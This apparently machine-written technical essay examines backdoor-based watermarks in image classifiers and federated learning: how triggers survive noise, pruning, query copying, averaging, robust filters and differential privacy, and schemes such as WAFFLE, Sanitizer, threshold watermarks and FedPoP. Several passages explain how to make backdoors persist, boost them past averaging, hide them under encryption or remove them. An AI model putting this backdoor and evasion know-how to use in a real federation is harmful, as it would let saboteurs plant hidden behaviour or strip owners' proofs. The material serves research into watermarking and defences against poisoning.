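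An exact trigger is easier to disrupt with noise in the input. When Qiu and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the images, the attack success rate of SEW dropped from 100% to 15%. Accuracy on ordinary images also fell, from 93% to 63%, so this defence would make a stolen model much less useful to the thief.

Pruning, which deletes neurons or weights that seem to contribute little, needs little data or training but is less effective against these marks. Qiu and colleagues pruned up to 80% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, and ordinary accuracy had again dropped sharply by the time the mark weakened. In the *X-Mark* tests, ordinary accuracy fell gradually as pruning increased, while the mark stayed the same. *StealthMark*'s attack success rate fell only slightly when half the parameters were pruned.

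### Copying through queries

A thief without the weights can train a new network on the answers of the owner's model. Since the thief never submits the secret triggers, the copy learns the backdoor only if the backdoor affects the model's answers to ordinary images or if the copy happens to generalise in the same way. Ngo and colleagues gave the thief the owner's training photographs and the original model's top answer for each. All the triggers had the label "airplane".

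| Network and embedding method | Noisy photographs | Text | House numbers | Altered photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Adi and colleagues | 0% | 1.5% | 18% | 19.5% |
| ResNet-18, ROWBACK | 0% | 6.5% | 42% | 26% |
| ResNet-18, certified | 0% | 4.5% | 30.5% | 14% |
| ResNet-18, entangled | 65.5% | 8.5% | 69% | 65% |
| ResNet-18, Gan and colleagues | 0% | 3.5% | 40.5% | 12.5% |
| ViT-S, Adi and colleagues | 4.5% | 4% | 27.5% | 26.5% |
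| ViT-S, certified | 30% | 3% | 87.5% | 38.5% |
| ViT-S, Gan and colleagues | 47% | 7.5% | 96.5% | 73.5% |

Text triggers almost never carried over, whatever the embedding method. The 96.5% result for house numbers on the transformer is strong evidence only if an unmarked transformer rarely classifies house numbers as airplanes.

Shafieinejad and colleagues made such copies with 20,000 to 30,000 queries and reduced the ASR on handwritten digits to between 8.5% and 9.6%, losing at most 0.3 percentage points of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the ASR fell to 8.1% for stamped text, 3.4% for noise and 20% for abstract images, and accuracy fell by up to 3.7 points. The copies took 158 to 244 minutes to train, while the originals took 112 to 178 minutes. A thief who also had the weights could reach the same accuracy in 20 to 33 minutes, or limit the loss to one point or less in two to three hours.

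Bansal and colleagues had trouble reproducing the complete removal of a mark that Shafieinejad and colleagues reported. They started from the marked model's weights and trained on its answers to new CIFAR-10 images. After 50 epochs, an ordinary text mark kept an ASR of 30% when the thief used only the top label, and 81% when the thief used the full list of class probabilities. Adding a penalty that shrinks the weights lowered the top-label figure to 8%. They had no access to Shafieinejad and colleagues' code and suspect that differences in the network or the penalty explain the discrepancy. The gap between 30% and 81% suggests that training on class probabilities preserves more of the backdoor while giving the thief more information about the ordinary task.

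## Getting a trigger through federated averaging

In federated learning, a client's trigger has to survive averaging and the other clients' training before the model is finished, whereas a thief usually fine-tunes a stolen model after its training has ended.

### Dilution and decay

Suppose the server picks n clients with equal amounts of data and sends them the current model w. Client k returns w + uₖ, where uₖ is the change it made by training. The new joint model is

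w + (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

If the first client's change is ordinary learning plus a trigger signal s, averaging over n clients adds the signal to the joint model as s/n.

Large federations rarely use every client in every round. If the server picks n of N clients at random, a given client takes part in a share n/N of the rounds, so its average contribution per round is

(n/N) × (1/n) × s = s/N

With 100 clients and 10 per round, a client takes part in about one round in ten and adds a tenth of its signal each time. Averaged over all rounds, it adds about a hundredth of its signal per round.

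Small contributions can add up, because the client starts each turn from the current joint model and trains in the missing part of the signal. If nothing weakened the signal between turns, each turn would close a tenth of the remaining gap, and the signal would reach 90% of full strength after 22 turns. But 22 turns take about 220 rounds, and the other clients' training weakens the signal between turns.

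A rough calculation shows where this leads. Suppose the signal loses 5% of its strength in every round without the client. Its average strength then settles at

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 18%

of what the client embeds in its own copy. Here 0.01 is the share of the missing strength that the client restores in an average round, and 0.9 × 0.05 is the share lost. The 5% is only an assumption, and the attack success rate (ASR) doesn't rise in proportion to the signal's strength. Still, a client that embeds its trigger at every opportunity may end up with a weak mark.

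Once the client stops embedding the trigger, its signal decays. At 5% a round, half the signal is gone after 14 rounds. Measured rates vary a lot. In the *Neurotoxin* experiments, the ordinary attack used for comparison fell below 50% after 11 rounds. A client that the server picks one time in ten has a 31% chance of missing any given 11 rounds in a row, and a 35% chance of missing all of the last ten rounds before the model's release. *When Federated Learning meets Watermarking* (2023), a survey of nine schemes, lists the fading of absent clients' marks among the open problems.

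### Boosting to make up for missed rounds

Yang and colleagues, whose keyed noise patches serve a company that joins its own federation as a client, have that client multiply its update by N/n. Its average contribution per round becomes

(n/N) × (N/n) × (1/n) × s = s/n

The first two factors cancel, but 1/n remains. The boost makes up for the rounds the company misses, but the server still averages its update with n − 1 others. Cancelling the averaging alone would take a boost of n, and cancelling both the averaging and the missed rounds would take a boost of N.

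This difference doesn't show in the example of 100 clients and 10 per round, because N/n and n are both 10. The boosted signal therefore enters at full strength whenever the company takes part, and in the rough calculation its average strength rises from 18% to 69%. With 50 of the 100 clients per round, the factor would be 2, and the signal would enter at a twenty-fifth of its strength. With 1,000 clients and 10 per round, the factor would be 100, and the signal would enter at ten times its full strength, which could damage the model.

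The client has to scale its change to the model, not the model's weights. The survey describes this boosting as multiplying the weights, but if nine clients return roughly w and one returns 10w, the average is 1.9w, and the joint model would probably stop working. Scaling only the change still magnifies the client's ordinary learning along with the trigger signal. If the client holds mostly pictures of dogs, the joint model will lean towards predicting dogs after each of the client's turns.

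Yang and colleagues simulated 100 clients on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with one IID split of the data and two non-IID splits. The ASR was above 98% after training in every case, and it stayed above 87% after 30 epochs of fine-tuning. These are good results, but we can't learn much about boosting from them, because Yang and colleagues give neither the number of clients per round nor the number of rounds, so the size of the boost is unknown. If all 100 clients took part in every round, the boost factor was 1, meaning no boost.

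### Repetition without boosting

In the *FedIPR* experiments, Li and colleagues relied on repetition alone. Each client mixed its own triggers into its training batches whenever it took part, and sent its update unscaled. With ten clients and 80 triggers each, the ASR on CIFAR-10 was 98.8%. It stayed above 99% when the clients had very different mixtures of classes, although ordinary accuracy fell to about 82%.

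They then had the server pick only some of the ten clients in each round. They report the marks held steady as long as it picked more than a fifth of them. But the worst match rates they list are much lower, at 68.75% (55 of 80) on CIFAR-10 and 62.5% (50 of 80) on CIFAR-100. Those are still overwhelming evidence, since an unmarked CIFAR-10 model would have about a 3 in 10³⁶ chance of matching 55, but a judge applying the strict Verify rule would reject both claims.

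With only ten clients, this is a mild test of dilution. A client's average contribution is s/N, regardless of how many clients the server picks. That is a tenth of its signal here, but would be a hundredth in a federation of 100. When the server picks two of the ten clients per round, each client is picked once every five rounds on average and then supplies half of the new model. The results support using repetition in a federation of a handful of hospitals, but they are weak evidence for using it with thousands of phones.

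### Letting the server renew the mark

A model's owner who controls the server can avoid dilution by embedding the mark after the averaging. In WAFFLE, the server first trains the randomly initialized model on the triggers until it classifies all of them correctly. After each aggregation, the server trains the averaged model on the triggers again, stopping when the ASR reaches 98% or after 100 passes. WAFFLE needs none of the clients' data and doesn't require clients to change anything. To disturb the ordinary task as little as possible, the retraining uses a low learning rate, 0.005 for handwritten digits and 0.0005 for CIFAR-10.

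Embedding the mark once, at the end of training, would be simpler, but a client could then steal a model that is almost as accurate and has no trigger. Every client receives the joint model in each round it joins, so it could keep a copy from the round before the mark was added.

Tekgul and colleagues compared WAFFLE with a mark that the server embeds only before the first round. They simulated 100 clients, with 10 taking part in each round, and varied how many passes each client made over its data. The table gives the ASR at the end of training, averaged over four kinds of trigger.

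| Passes per client, rounds | MNIST, marked once | MNIST, renewed | CIFAR-10, marked once | CIFAR-10, renewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pass, 250 rounds | 24% | 99% | 15% | 99% |
| 5 passes, 200 rounds | 30% | 99% | 14% | 99.5% |
| 10 passes, 150 rounds | 22.75% | 98.5% | 15% | 99% |
| 20 passes, 100 rounds | 31% | 98.75% | 16% | 99.75% |

On average, the mark embedded once fell from 100% to 27% on MNIST and 15% on CIFAR-10, well below the 47% threshold. Tekgul and colleagues report only these final values, so we can't tell how many rounds the decay took. The test was also harsh, because they embedded the mark in a randomly initialized network, which then learned its whole task from the clients' training. A mark in a model that was already accurate would probably have lasted longer.

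The server keeps retraining until the ASR reaches 98%, so the scores near 99% are almost built into the procedure. They show that the server can restore the mark every time. Better evidence that the mark survives a round is that restoring it took only about 3% as much work as the clients' own training. The procedure also worked with very uneven data. When each client held only two classes, the final ASR was 99% to 100%, and ordinary accuracy was within one percentage point of an unmarked model's.

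However, WAFFLE can greatly reduce the accuracy of some networks. Shao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *FedTracker*, applied it to two networks with batch normalisation, which also caused trouble for Gan and colleagues. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 86–90% to 21–33%. The server retrains only on noise images, whose average and spread are far from those of photographs, so the batch normalisation layers end up scaled for the wrong kind of input. Tekgul and colleagues had used a version of VGG16 without these layers.

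Shao and colleagues fix this in two ways. The server freezes the batch normalisation layers while it embeds the mark, and it avoids undoing what the clients have taught the model. To do the latter, it keeps a running record m of the direction in which the clients' updates have moved the weights. If a retraining step d points against that direction, so that d·m is negative, the server removes the conflicting part:

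d′ = d − (d·m / ‖m‖²) m

The corrected step d′ is at right angles to m, so to a first approximation it neither helps nor harms the ordinary task.

This method reduced accuracy by no more than 1%, but the mark was sometimes weaker. Shao and colleagues had the server pick 40% of the clients in each round. As the number of clients rose from 10 to 50, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 98.9% to 82.7% on AlexNet, an older image network, but stayed above 99% throughout on VGG16.

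### Thieves inside the federation

Every client in these experiments is well placed to steal the model because it has a copy and some suitable data, though usually not enough. In the WAFFLE experiments, each client held 500 photographs from CIFAR-10 or 600 handwritten digits.

One client fine-tuned its copy for 100 epochs at the learning rate used in the federated training (0.01 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for the digits). The ASR ended between 93% and 99.8% on CIFAR-10 and between 88% and 98% on the digits, with most of the drop in the first 20 epochs. These learning rates are not especially low, so the mark more likely lasted because the client had little data. A model that already fits 500 photographs makes few errors on them, so further training on them changes it little. Ngo and colleagues used about thirty times as many photographs, and their fine-tuning weakened every mark they tested.

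Tekgul and colleagues then let clients pool their data. They counted a removal as successful if the ASR fell below 47% and ordinary accuracy fell by less than five percentage points. The table gives the smallest share of the 100 clients that had to collude for a removal to succeed.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 50% | 50% |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 40% | 40% |
| Reconstructing the triggers and unlearning them | 40% | 10% |
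| Detecting trigger queries | Not tested | 50% |

The 10% figure assumes the thief knows that the model carries a mark and that each class has its own pattern. With that knowledge, a single client could cut the ASR on CIFAR-10 to between 25% and 35%, but accuracy dropped from about 86% to about 75%. Ten clients together lost about half as much accuracy, close to the five-point limit.

Tekgul and colleagues think such collusion is impractical because clients would have to show one another their private data. That is reasonable for phones, but in a federation of ten hospitals, each holding a tenth of the data, one dishonest hospital has as large a share as ten colluding clients in this experiment. Tekgul and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with more than a tenth of the training data could remove the mark without losing accuracy.

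The 50% figure for detecting queries is too optimistic because it applies only when clients hold uneven data. With a balanced sample, one client's detector caught 64% of the triggers. If that client answered the flagged queries at random, the owner would see about 42 matches out of 100, below the threshold of 47. A lower threshold would solve this, since an unmarked model would reach 42 matches less than once in 10¹⁵ tries.

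Uneven data makes it harder for a thief to detect trigger queries, but it can also make fine-tuning more damaging to the mark. When Shao and colleagues had one client fine-tune its copy for 30 epochs on unbalanced data, the ASR fell to a low of between 60% and 70%. They suggest that the unbalanced data pulls the model towards a different solution. The thief's copy should also become worse at recognising classes missing from that data.

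### Filters that remove unusual updates

A server that worries about sabotage can restrict what any client contributes, and the same restrictions weaken honest marks. The simplest is clipping, in which the server shrinks any update u whose length exceeds a limit C:

u → u × min(1, C / ‖u‖)

If a client's update is already at the limit, multiplying it by ten changes nothing, because the server scales it back down to the limit. No client can move the joint model by more than C/n in a round, so boosting works only for clients whose ordinary updates are well below the limit.

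Robust aggregation replaces the plain average with a rule that discards outliers. A trimmed mean sorts the clients' values for each weight and drops the highest and lowest before averaging. Multi-Krum keeps only the updates that lie closest to the others, and Bulyan combines the two ideas. None of these rules can distinguish an honest trigger from a malicious one, because both push the model in a direction that the other clients' data doesn't support.

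Li and colleagues tested all three with ten clients on CIFAR-10. The ASR fell from 98.8% under federated averaging to 79.8% with Multi-Krum, 68.7% with Bulyan and 63.3% with the trimmed mean, all far above chance. But every client was embedding a mark, so marked updates were normal in that federation. A lone marked update should stand out more. This fits a language-model experiment by Huang and colleagues, in which only two of 30 clients used watermarked text and a filter removed all evidence of it. That watermark was not a trigger, however.

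A server-side mark avoids the problem because the server embeds it after filtering the updates. Tekgul and colleagues say that WAFFLE therefore works with any aggregation rule. A client has to make its marked update resemble the others, as the survey recommends, or rely on the server being unable to inspect it. The company in Yang and colleagues' paper relies on encryption, which hides each update from the server, so a boosted one goes unnoticed. Encryption would hide a saboteur's boosted update equally well, and Shao and colleagues object to client-side marks because nobody can check whether a client is embedding a watermark or something harmful. The survey also found that many of the nine schemes had never been tested alongside defences against sabotage.

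### Noise and differential privacy

In some federations, each client adds random noise to its update to protect its data. If the noise is independent across clients and has standard deviation σ on each weight, averaging n clients reduces that deviation to σ/√n. It also shrinks a trigger signal of size s that only one client adds to s/n, so the signal gets weaker relative to the noise as the number of clients grows. With ten clients, the noise falls to about a third of its original size and the signal to a tenth.

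Repeated embedding can overcome this. Li and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.003 with little effect on the marks, whose worst results were 97.5% on CIFAR-10 and 93.75% on CIFAR-100. In these tests, stronger noise severely reduced the classifier's ordinary accuracy, making the model useless while the marks still worked.

Those results shouldn't be read as showing that marks are compatible with strong privacy. Differential privacy is a formal promise that the result of training would be almost as likely without a given person's data. If the promise covers whole clients, it directly limits what a participation test can achieve:

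P(pass with the client) ≤ e^ε × P(pass without the client) + δ

Here ε measures how much the client may affect the result, and δ is a small allowance for failure. Suppose ε is 2 and the judge wants an innocent model to pass only once in a million tests. Then a model that the client did help to train can pass at most 7.4 times in a million, plus δ. No trigger design can avoid this limit, because the guarantee covers every test that anyone could run on the model.

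The noise in the *FedIPR* tests therefore can't have given whole clients strong protection, or the marks would have disappeared. A guarantee that covers only single training examples is weaker, so a mark made of 80 examples can survive it. Neither kind of guarantee affects an owner's mark that the server embeds, because its triggers are not part of any client's data.

So proving that a hospital took part is the opposite of what client-level privacy offers. The hospitals would have to choose between the two before training begins.

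### How the other clients' settings affect decay

How long a trigger lasts after the client inserting it stops depends heavily on the training settings of the honest clients, who don't know about it. Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, looked at 15 prominent papers on federated backdoors and found that these settings were mostly ad hoc. They then varied the settings and measured each backdoor's 50%-lifespan, which ends at the last round with an attack success rate above 50%.

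Lachnit and Karame's clearest example is the A3FL attack. In the original experiments, the honest clients' learning rate dropped sharply just as the attack began, so their later training did little to weaken the backdoor. When Lachnit and Karame kept the rate constant at 0.02, the backdoor's lifespan fell by up to 79% and its average attack success rate after the attack fell by about 42%. Ordinary accuracy also fell, by up to 9.7%.

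A more careful choice of settings shortened the same backdoor's lifespan further, with less loss of ordinary accuracy. Without any filter, it cut the lifespan by 98.6% and lowered accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. A backdoor that would have lasted 1,000 rounds would then last 14. These settings include the learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes over the local data. Lachnit and Karame argue that well-chosen values make a model learn general patterns instead of memorising its training data, and a backdoor relies on memorisation. Larger learning rates also move the weights further, which wore down triggers in ordinary fine-tuning.

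These were attacks, but an honest client's mark decays in the same way. A high ASR in one federation therefore poorly predicts the ASR in another unless the clients train with similar settings. The server normally chooses these settings for every client. An operator who doesn't want contributors to have lasting proof could choose settings that erase triggers quickly, and the choice would look like routine tuning. The same settings would suit an inclusion test, which needs each client's signal to fade before that client's next turn.

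Attack research also offers ways to make a backdoor last, but not all suit a claimant. A3FL predicts how the joint model will change and keeps adjusting the trigger to match. A claimant can't do that, because a commitment made before training fixes the trigger. Chameleon keeps the trigger fixed and changes how the client trains, so that the network represents trigger images much like ordinary images of the target class, such as a stamped dog much like a bird. Other clients' training on real birds should then weaken the backdoor less. FCBA splits the trigger into parts and spreads them over several clients, which would suit a group of hospitals making a joint claim better than one hospital acting alone.

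Even these methods depend on the other clients. Lachnit and Karame found that well-chosen settings weakened every attack they tested. Against Chameleon, those settings combined with a filter called FoolsGold lowered the ASR by up to 59.9 percentage points compared with the usual settings. A client that needs its mark in the released model does better to keep embedding it until training ends than to rely on one durable signal.

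## When every participant embeds its own trigger

If all ten hospitals want separate proof that they took part, the joint classifier has to learn ten trigger sets on top of its ordinary task. The *FedIPR* scheme works this way. According to *Harmless Backdoor-based Client-side Watermarking in Federated Learning* (Luo and Chow, 2024), each FedIPR client also embeds a private mark in the model's weights, which it can read only if it has the suspect model's weights.

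### How many marks fit

*Towards Practical Watermark for Deep Neural Networks in Federated Learning* (2021) defines a model's watermark capacity as the largest number of keys that a scheme can embed and still verify before performance on the main task drops by a chosen amount. A network's capacity therefore depends on the scheme and on how much accuracy the participants will give up.

The ten clients in the *FedIPR* experiments embedded a total of 800 triggers in a CIFAR-10 classifier, and nearly all of them worked. That is plenty for ten hospitals, but it doesn't show how many triggers a classifier can hold. A hundred clients with 80 triggers each would add 8,000 triggers to the 50,000 ordinary training photographs.

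Clients could manage with fewer triggers. With 20 randomly labelled triggers and ten classes, an unmarked model has about a 1 in 140,000 chance of matching at least half the labels. If 100 clients each tested the same unmarked model with their own 20 triggers, only 2,000 in total, the chance that it would reach that threshold for any client is about 1 in 1,400.

When clients embed marks in a model's weights, the number of weights used limits how many bits are guaranteed to fit. Such schemes often read each bit as the sign of a secret weighted sum of M weights. If K clients embed N bits each, their sums can be linearly independent only when KN is at most M. If the sums are independent, some setting of the weights gives every client the correct bits. When KN exceeds M, one client's bits can force another's to be wrong. Even within the limit, the same weights must also perform the model's ordinary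 task.

Short marks save space but are weaker evidence. *FedCIP* (2023) joins the clients' bits end to end, so eight clients with 10 bits each make an 80-bit mark. A model with random bits has a 1 in 2⁸⁰ chance of matching the whole mark but a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching a given client's 10 bits, so the group's claim is strong but a single client's is weak.

Embedding many marks can also reduce accuracy. Luo and Chow simulated 20 clients, each of which stamped its own pattern on 10% of its data and changed the labels. Accuracy fell from 92.1% to 88.1% on CIFAR-10, and by 4.4 and 5.9 percentage points on two other image datasets. Some of that loss probably comes from training on so many mislabelled photographs rather than from limited network capacity.

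### Similar triggers and successive triggers

Two hospitals might both choose a red square as their trigger, one with the label "bird" and the other with "truck". The classifier gives one answer per picture, so their success rates on the same stamped pictures can't add up to more than 100%. When Luo and Chow gave several pairs of clients identical triggers with different labels, the average ASR of the clients' marks fell from 98.9% to 62.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 100% to 49.3% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Randomly drawn abstract pictures would hardly ever coincide, so the problem mainly affects simple stamps.

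Triggers can interfere even when they look nothing alike. *Coward* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to label slightly warped images as class 1, then trained it to label images with a small pixel pattern as class 0. As the classifier learned the pixel pattern, the warp's attack success rate (ASR) fell steadily, and clearly more than it did under ordinary fine-tuning.

They saw the same effect in simulated federations. In one, the server planted a mark in the joint model each round, and ten clients trained the model. After 20 honest rounds, one client began planting a backdoor with a different label. The ASR of the server's mark dropped to nearly zero in that client's model and stayed high in the other nine. In a larger federation, with ten of 100 clients taking part per round, the mark's ASR mostly stayed above 50% in the honest clients' models.

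Trying to keep an older mark can also weaken the new one. In another test, the attacking client guessed the label of the server's mark and trained on a similar mark alongside its own backdoor. The backdoor's ASR in that client's model fell from 98.9% to 90.4% when the client changed its guess every five rounds, and to 73.9% when the guess changed every round.

Li, Gu and colleagues think that a network represents unfamiliar patterns in much the same region. Training the network to give that region a new label overwrites the old one, while backdoors with the same label tend to coexist. But if all ten hospitals chose "bird" to avoid interference, the classifier might label almost any odd stamp "bird", and a hospital that had never taken part could pass the test. The right control is a joint model trained with the other nine hospitals' triggers but not the claimant's, because an unmarked model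 would underestimate the null rate.

Successive marks don't always interfere so badly. Adi and colleagues' first set of abstract pictures kept working after they added a second, perhaps because a model has to memorise such pictures one by one. From a stamp with a single label, a model probably learns a more general rule, which is more likely to override other marks.

Clients' triggers can also coexist in the model if each client keeps training on its own. The client most at risk of losing its trigger is therefore one that leaves early while others continue to embed new ones.

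*Coward* uses this interference to detect attackers, which is a more immediate danger for honest clients. The server plants its own mark and rejects any returned model in which the mark's ASR is below 5%. On CIFAR-10, this caught 99% of malicious updates and wrongly rejected about 4% to 10% of honest ones, depending on how unevenly the clients' data was distributed. A hospital planting a participation trigger changes the model in much the same way as an attacker, so the server would probably reject its update too. A federation would struggle to use both this defence and separate client triggers.

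### Cover for a harmful backdoor

If every client is allowed to plant a backdoor, a malicious client can plant a dangerous one and claim it is a watermark, so the server's operator has good reason to be suspicious.

Ten of the 20 clients in Luo and Chow's simulation were malicious. Without any defence, the malicious backdoors in the finished models worked on 95% to 99% of stamped natural images.

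Luo and Chow propose moving every backdoor, honest or not, to artificial images that the model should never meet in use. Their method, Sanitizer, runs on the server. In each round, it processes each client's model before averaging:

1. Using a small reserve of clean images, the server trains a copy of the model to get ordinary images wrong. Ordinary accuracy collapses quickly, but the backdoor survives.
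2. The server measures how much the weights of each neuron or channel changed. It takes the 20% in each layer that changed most as the part responsible for the backdoor.
3. It copies that part into a small network with the same inputs and outputs. On CIFAR-10, these small networks averaged 99.98% on the triggers but only 14.6% on ordinary images.
4. It searches for a patch that makes the small network give one answer to many different images.
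5. It sets the suspicious neurons or channels to zero in the client's model, then averages the cleaned models.

For the search, the server places a candidate pattern Δ on an ordinary image x with a mask m, which sets where and how strongly the pattern shows:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

It adjusts m and Δ to minimise

L(f(x′), y) + λ|m|

where f is the small network, y a possible target label, and L the loss for failing to produce that label. The term λ|m| favours small patches, because a large enough patch could produce almost any answer.

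A complete search in every round would take too long, so the server makes only two passes over its data per round and resumes each client's search where it stopped. It gradually reconstructs the trigger over the 100 rounds, then identifies the target label as the one with an unusual result.

After the last round, the server assigns each client its own background, such as a solid colour. It trains the final model to give that client's chosen answer when the recovered trigger appears on that background, and to classify ordinary images correctly. The client receives its background as a secret key for later tests.

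The table compares models trained without and with Sanitizer. Tiny ImageNet is a collection with 200 classes.

| Data and triggers | Honest marks: without → with | Harmful backdoors on natural images: without → with | Ordinary accuracy: without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, no conflicts | 100% → 99.2% | 99.0% → 13.8% | 84.1% → 87.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, conflicts | 49.3% → 100% | 97.8% → 11.2% | 88.1% → 87.0% |
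| CIFAR-10, no conflicts | 98.9% → 99.95% | 97.0% → 12.2% | 88.1% → 87.2% |
| CIFAR-10, conflicts | 62.3% → 99.75% | 98.2% → 10.6% | 87.5% → 86.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet, no conflicts | 97.0% → 100% | 97.9% → 1.6% | 52.2% → 51.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet, conflicts | 67.9% → 98.7% | 95.4% → 3.0% | 51.6% → 50.2% |

Sanitizer resolves the conflicts and reduces the success rate of the harmful backdoors to roughly chance. Most of the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 comes from letting clients plant backdoors, and Sanitizer adds less than one percentage point.

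On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, Sanitizer's extra work took 28 seconds per round, or about 47 minutes over 100 rounds, compared with 142.5 seconds per round for a complete search on the full models. Sanitizer also cut the memory needed for each client's model from 1,322 to 194 megabytes, so a graphics card with 32 gigabytes could process more than 175 clients' models at once instead of about 25.

The main drawback is that clients have to trust the server. It has to inspect each client's model separately, which secure aggregation prevents. It also needs clean data, and in these tests it held an amount equal to 5% of the whole dataset. The ten hospitals would have to trust the server with models that may reveal something about their patients, even though they may want proof of participation because they don't trust the server's operator. *FLClear* (Gu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar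 objection to earlier remedies for collisions, which it says either limit the number of clients or assume an honest server.

In Sanitizer, the server removes the client's backdoor before averaging and later embeds a replacement itself. It could also embed a backdoor for a hospital that never took part, or omit one for a hospital that did. A successful test therefore shows that the server embedded a backdoor for this client, which is weaker evidence of participation than a backdoor that reached the joint model through the client's own training.

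False acceptances may also be common. If a client's test images all have the same background, trigger and label, an unrelated ten-class model could pass about one time in ten by chance, no matter how many images the client tests.

### One mark for the whole group

Separate marks compete for space, but a shared mark can grow stronger as clients add to it. In *PPFL-RDSN* (2025), all the clients use one secret key to choose the same weights and push them in the same directions, so their contributions reinforce each other under federated averaging. But every client has the whole key, so any one of them could claim sole ownership of the model or use the key to remove the mark.

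*Collaborative Threshold Watermarking* (Bakr, Ambreth and Lukas, 2026) splits the key into K shares, one per client, so that any t clients can verify the mark together but a smaller group can't. If the ten hospitals set t at six, any six of them could prove that a stolen model came from their collaboration.

The mark is a small shift of the model's weights in a secret direction τ, rather than a backdoor. τ is a list of random numbers, one for each weight. In the protocol on the project page for *Collaborative Threshold Watermarking* (2026), a trusted dealer creates τ, gives each client a share, publishes a commitment to τ and deletes the original. A protocol without a dealer can also do this. In each round, the clients add scaled pieces of τ to their models and send the marked models through secure aggregation. The pieces add up to τ in the joint model, but the server never sees an individual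 piece.

To test a suspect model with weights θ, each client i in the coalition multiplies θ by its share sᵢ, weight by weight, and adds up the results. The coalition then combines these totals:

⟨θ, τ⟩ = Σ λᵢ ⟨θ, sᵢ⟩

The brackets stand for that multiply-and-add operation, and the public numbers λᵢ make the shares combine correctly. The clients learn how closely the weights align with τ without revealing τ to one another. They convert the result to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the value expected from an unmarked model, and accept the claim if the score is at least 4. An unmarked model would pass about once in 31,000 tests.

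Bakr and colleagues compared a shared mark with giving each client its own direction. The average of K unrelated directions shrinks as 1/√K, so the signal weakens as more clients join. The separate marks fell below the threshold at 16 clients. The shared mark stayed above it at 128 clients, the largest number they tried, even though they embedded it at a quarter of the strength.

At that strength, accuracy with 32 clients fell from 88.1% to 87.9% on CIFAR-10 and hardly changed on CIFAR-100. At four times the strength, it fell to 86.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 61.3% to 58.8% on CIFAR-100.

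The coalition could also detect the mark after a thief with up to 20% of the training data fine-tuned the model for 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.001, unless the model had lost a lot of accuracy. Bansal and colleagues' ordinary text triggers faded much sooner under similar training, though their thief had more data. The coalition's mark probably lasted longer because fine-tuning doesn't specifically push the weights against a secret direction. Training a new network on the old one's answers did remove the mark, because the new weights have no connection with τ.

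This test requires the suspect model's weights, and Bakr and colleagues assume that all clients follow the protocol during training. The mark also can't settle a dispute within the group. If nine hospitals deny that the tenth took part, the tenth has only one share of the key, and the mark looks the same whoever tests it.

### Signatures without a mark

Cryptographic credentials can identify members of the group without using more of the network's capacity. In *FedZKP* (2023), each client creates a secret and derives a public value from it. The server hashes all the public values together, and the clients embed that one hash in the model. A client can later prove in zero knowledge that it holds one of the secrets. Luo and Chow describe a related scheme, *FedSOV* (2023), as an extension of *FedIPR* in which large numbers of clients prove their credentials with digital signatures.

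*FedPoP* (İşler, van Kempen and colleagues, 2025) leaves the model unmarked. The clients train as usual under secure aggregation, and each one that stays online signs the combined model. If at least t of them sign, the server merges their partial signatures into a threshold signature, which anyone can check with a single public key and which doesn't reveal who signed. The server also gives the participants a shared secret key.

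Later, a client proves its participation to a company that runs the model:

1. The client sends a hash of the model it helped to train, and the company compares it with the hash of its own model.
2. The company sends a disguised challenge, which the client answers using the shared secret key.
3. The company checks the answer against a value it received from the server, and checks the group's signature on the model.

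The company learns that the client belonged to the group, but not which member it was or whether it has made such a proof before. In the prototype, the scheme added 0.97 seconds to each round, and a proof took 0.0612 seconds. The scheme uses no trigger that could weaken accuracy, and the network's capacity does not limit it.

But the proof fails if someone has fine-tuned the copy. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so the company would reject the client at the first step. The formal definition of a valid proof also requires the two models to be identical. The signature is still good evidence about the original model, but the client would need something else, such as a trigger that survived the fine-tuning or a shared mark in the weights, to show that the altered copy came from it.

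FedPoP also relies on the company's cooperation. İşler and colleagues assume that the company follows the protocol, even if it is curious about the client. That assumption fits a patient or hospital asking an honest company to remove its contribution, which is one of the uses they suggest. A thief could refuse to take part, or could supply the hash of a different model. All participants also receive the same signature and secret key, so one of them could give both to an outsider, who would then pass the test.

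Unlike a trigger, a signature doesn't show that a participant influenced the weights, only that it took part. A free-rider that returned random noise could still sign the combined model and later prove that it had taken part. The ten hospitals could use both methods by embedding one shared mark and signing the finished model. The mark would link an altered copy to the original, which the signature would link to the group.

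Even then, the signature wouldn't show that the server had counted every hospital's update, because under secure aggregation the clients sign the combined model that the server returns.

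## Per-round proofs that later training is meant to erase

Secure aggregation hides each hospital's update from the server, but it also leaves the hospitals unable to tell whether the combined model they receive averages ten updates or nine.

A server can leave out a hospital's update by pretending that the hospital has disconnected. In a common type of secure aggregation, clients add random masks to their updates, and the masks cancel in the total. If a client drops out, its masks don't cancel, so the others help the server remove them. *Enhancing Cryptographic Collaborative Learning with Differential Privacy* (2026) describes how a server could unmask a client's update by falsely reporting that the client dropped out. The usual remedy gives each client a second mask and lets the server recover only one of the two. This keeps the update secret, but the server can still leave it out of the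 total.

Qin and colleagues designed their trigger test to expose such omissions without changing the secure aggregation protocol.

### One round of the test

Before training, each client chooses a secret patch and a target label, and stamps the patch on a tenth of its own data to make a trigger set. The clients take turns as tester, in an order they keep from the server. In each round, the tester does the following:

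1. It computes g, the gradient from its ordinary data, as every other client does.
2. It estimates the next joint model, w̃.
3. It computes the gradient that would teach w̃ the trigger set T.
4. It multiplies that gradient by a boosting factor α, adds g, and sends the result through secure aggregation.
5. It runs T through the new joint model and accepts the round if the ASR is at least 0.7.

In outline, the tester sends

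ĝ = g + α ∇L(w̃, T)

where L(w̃, T) is the loss of the estimated model on the trigger set, and ∇ gives its slope with respect to each weight.

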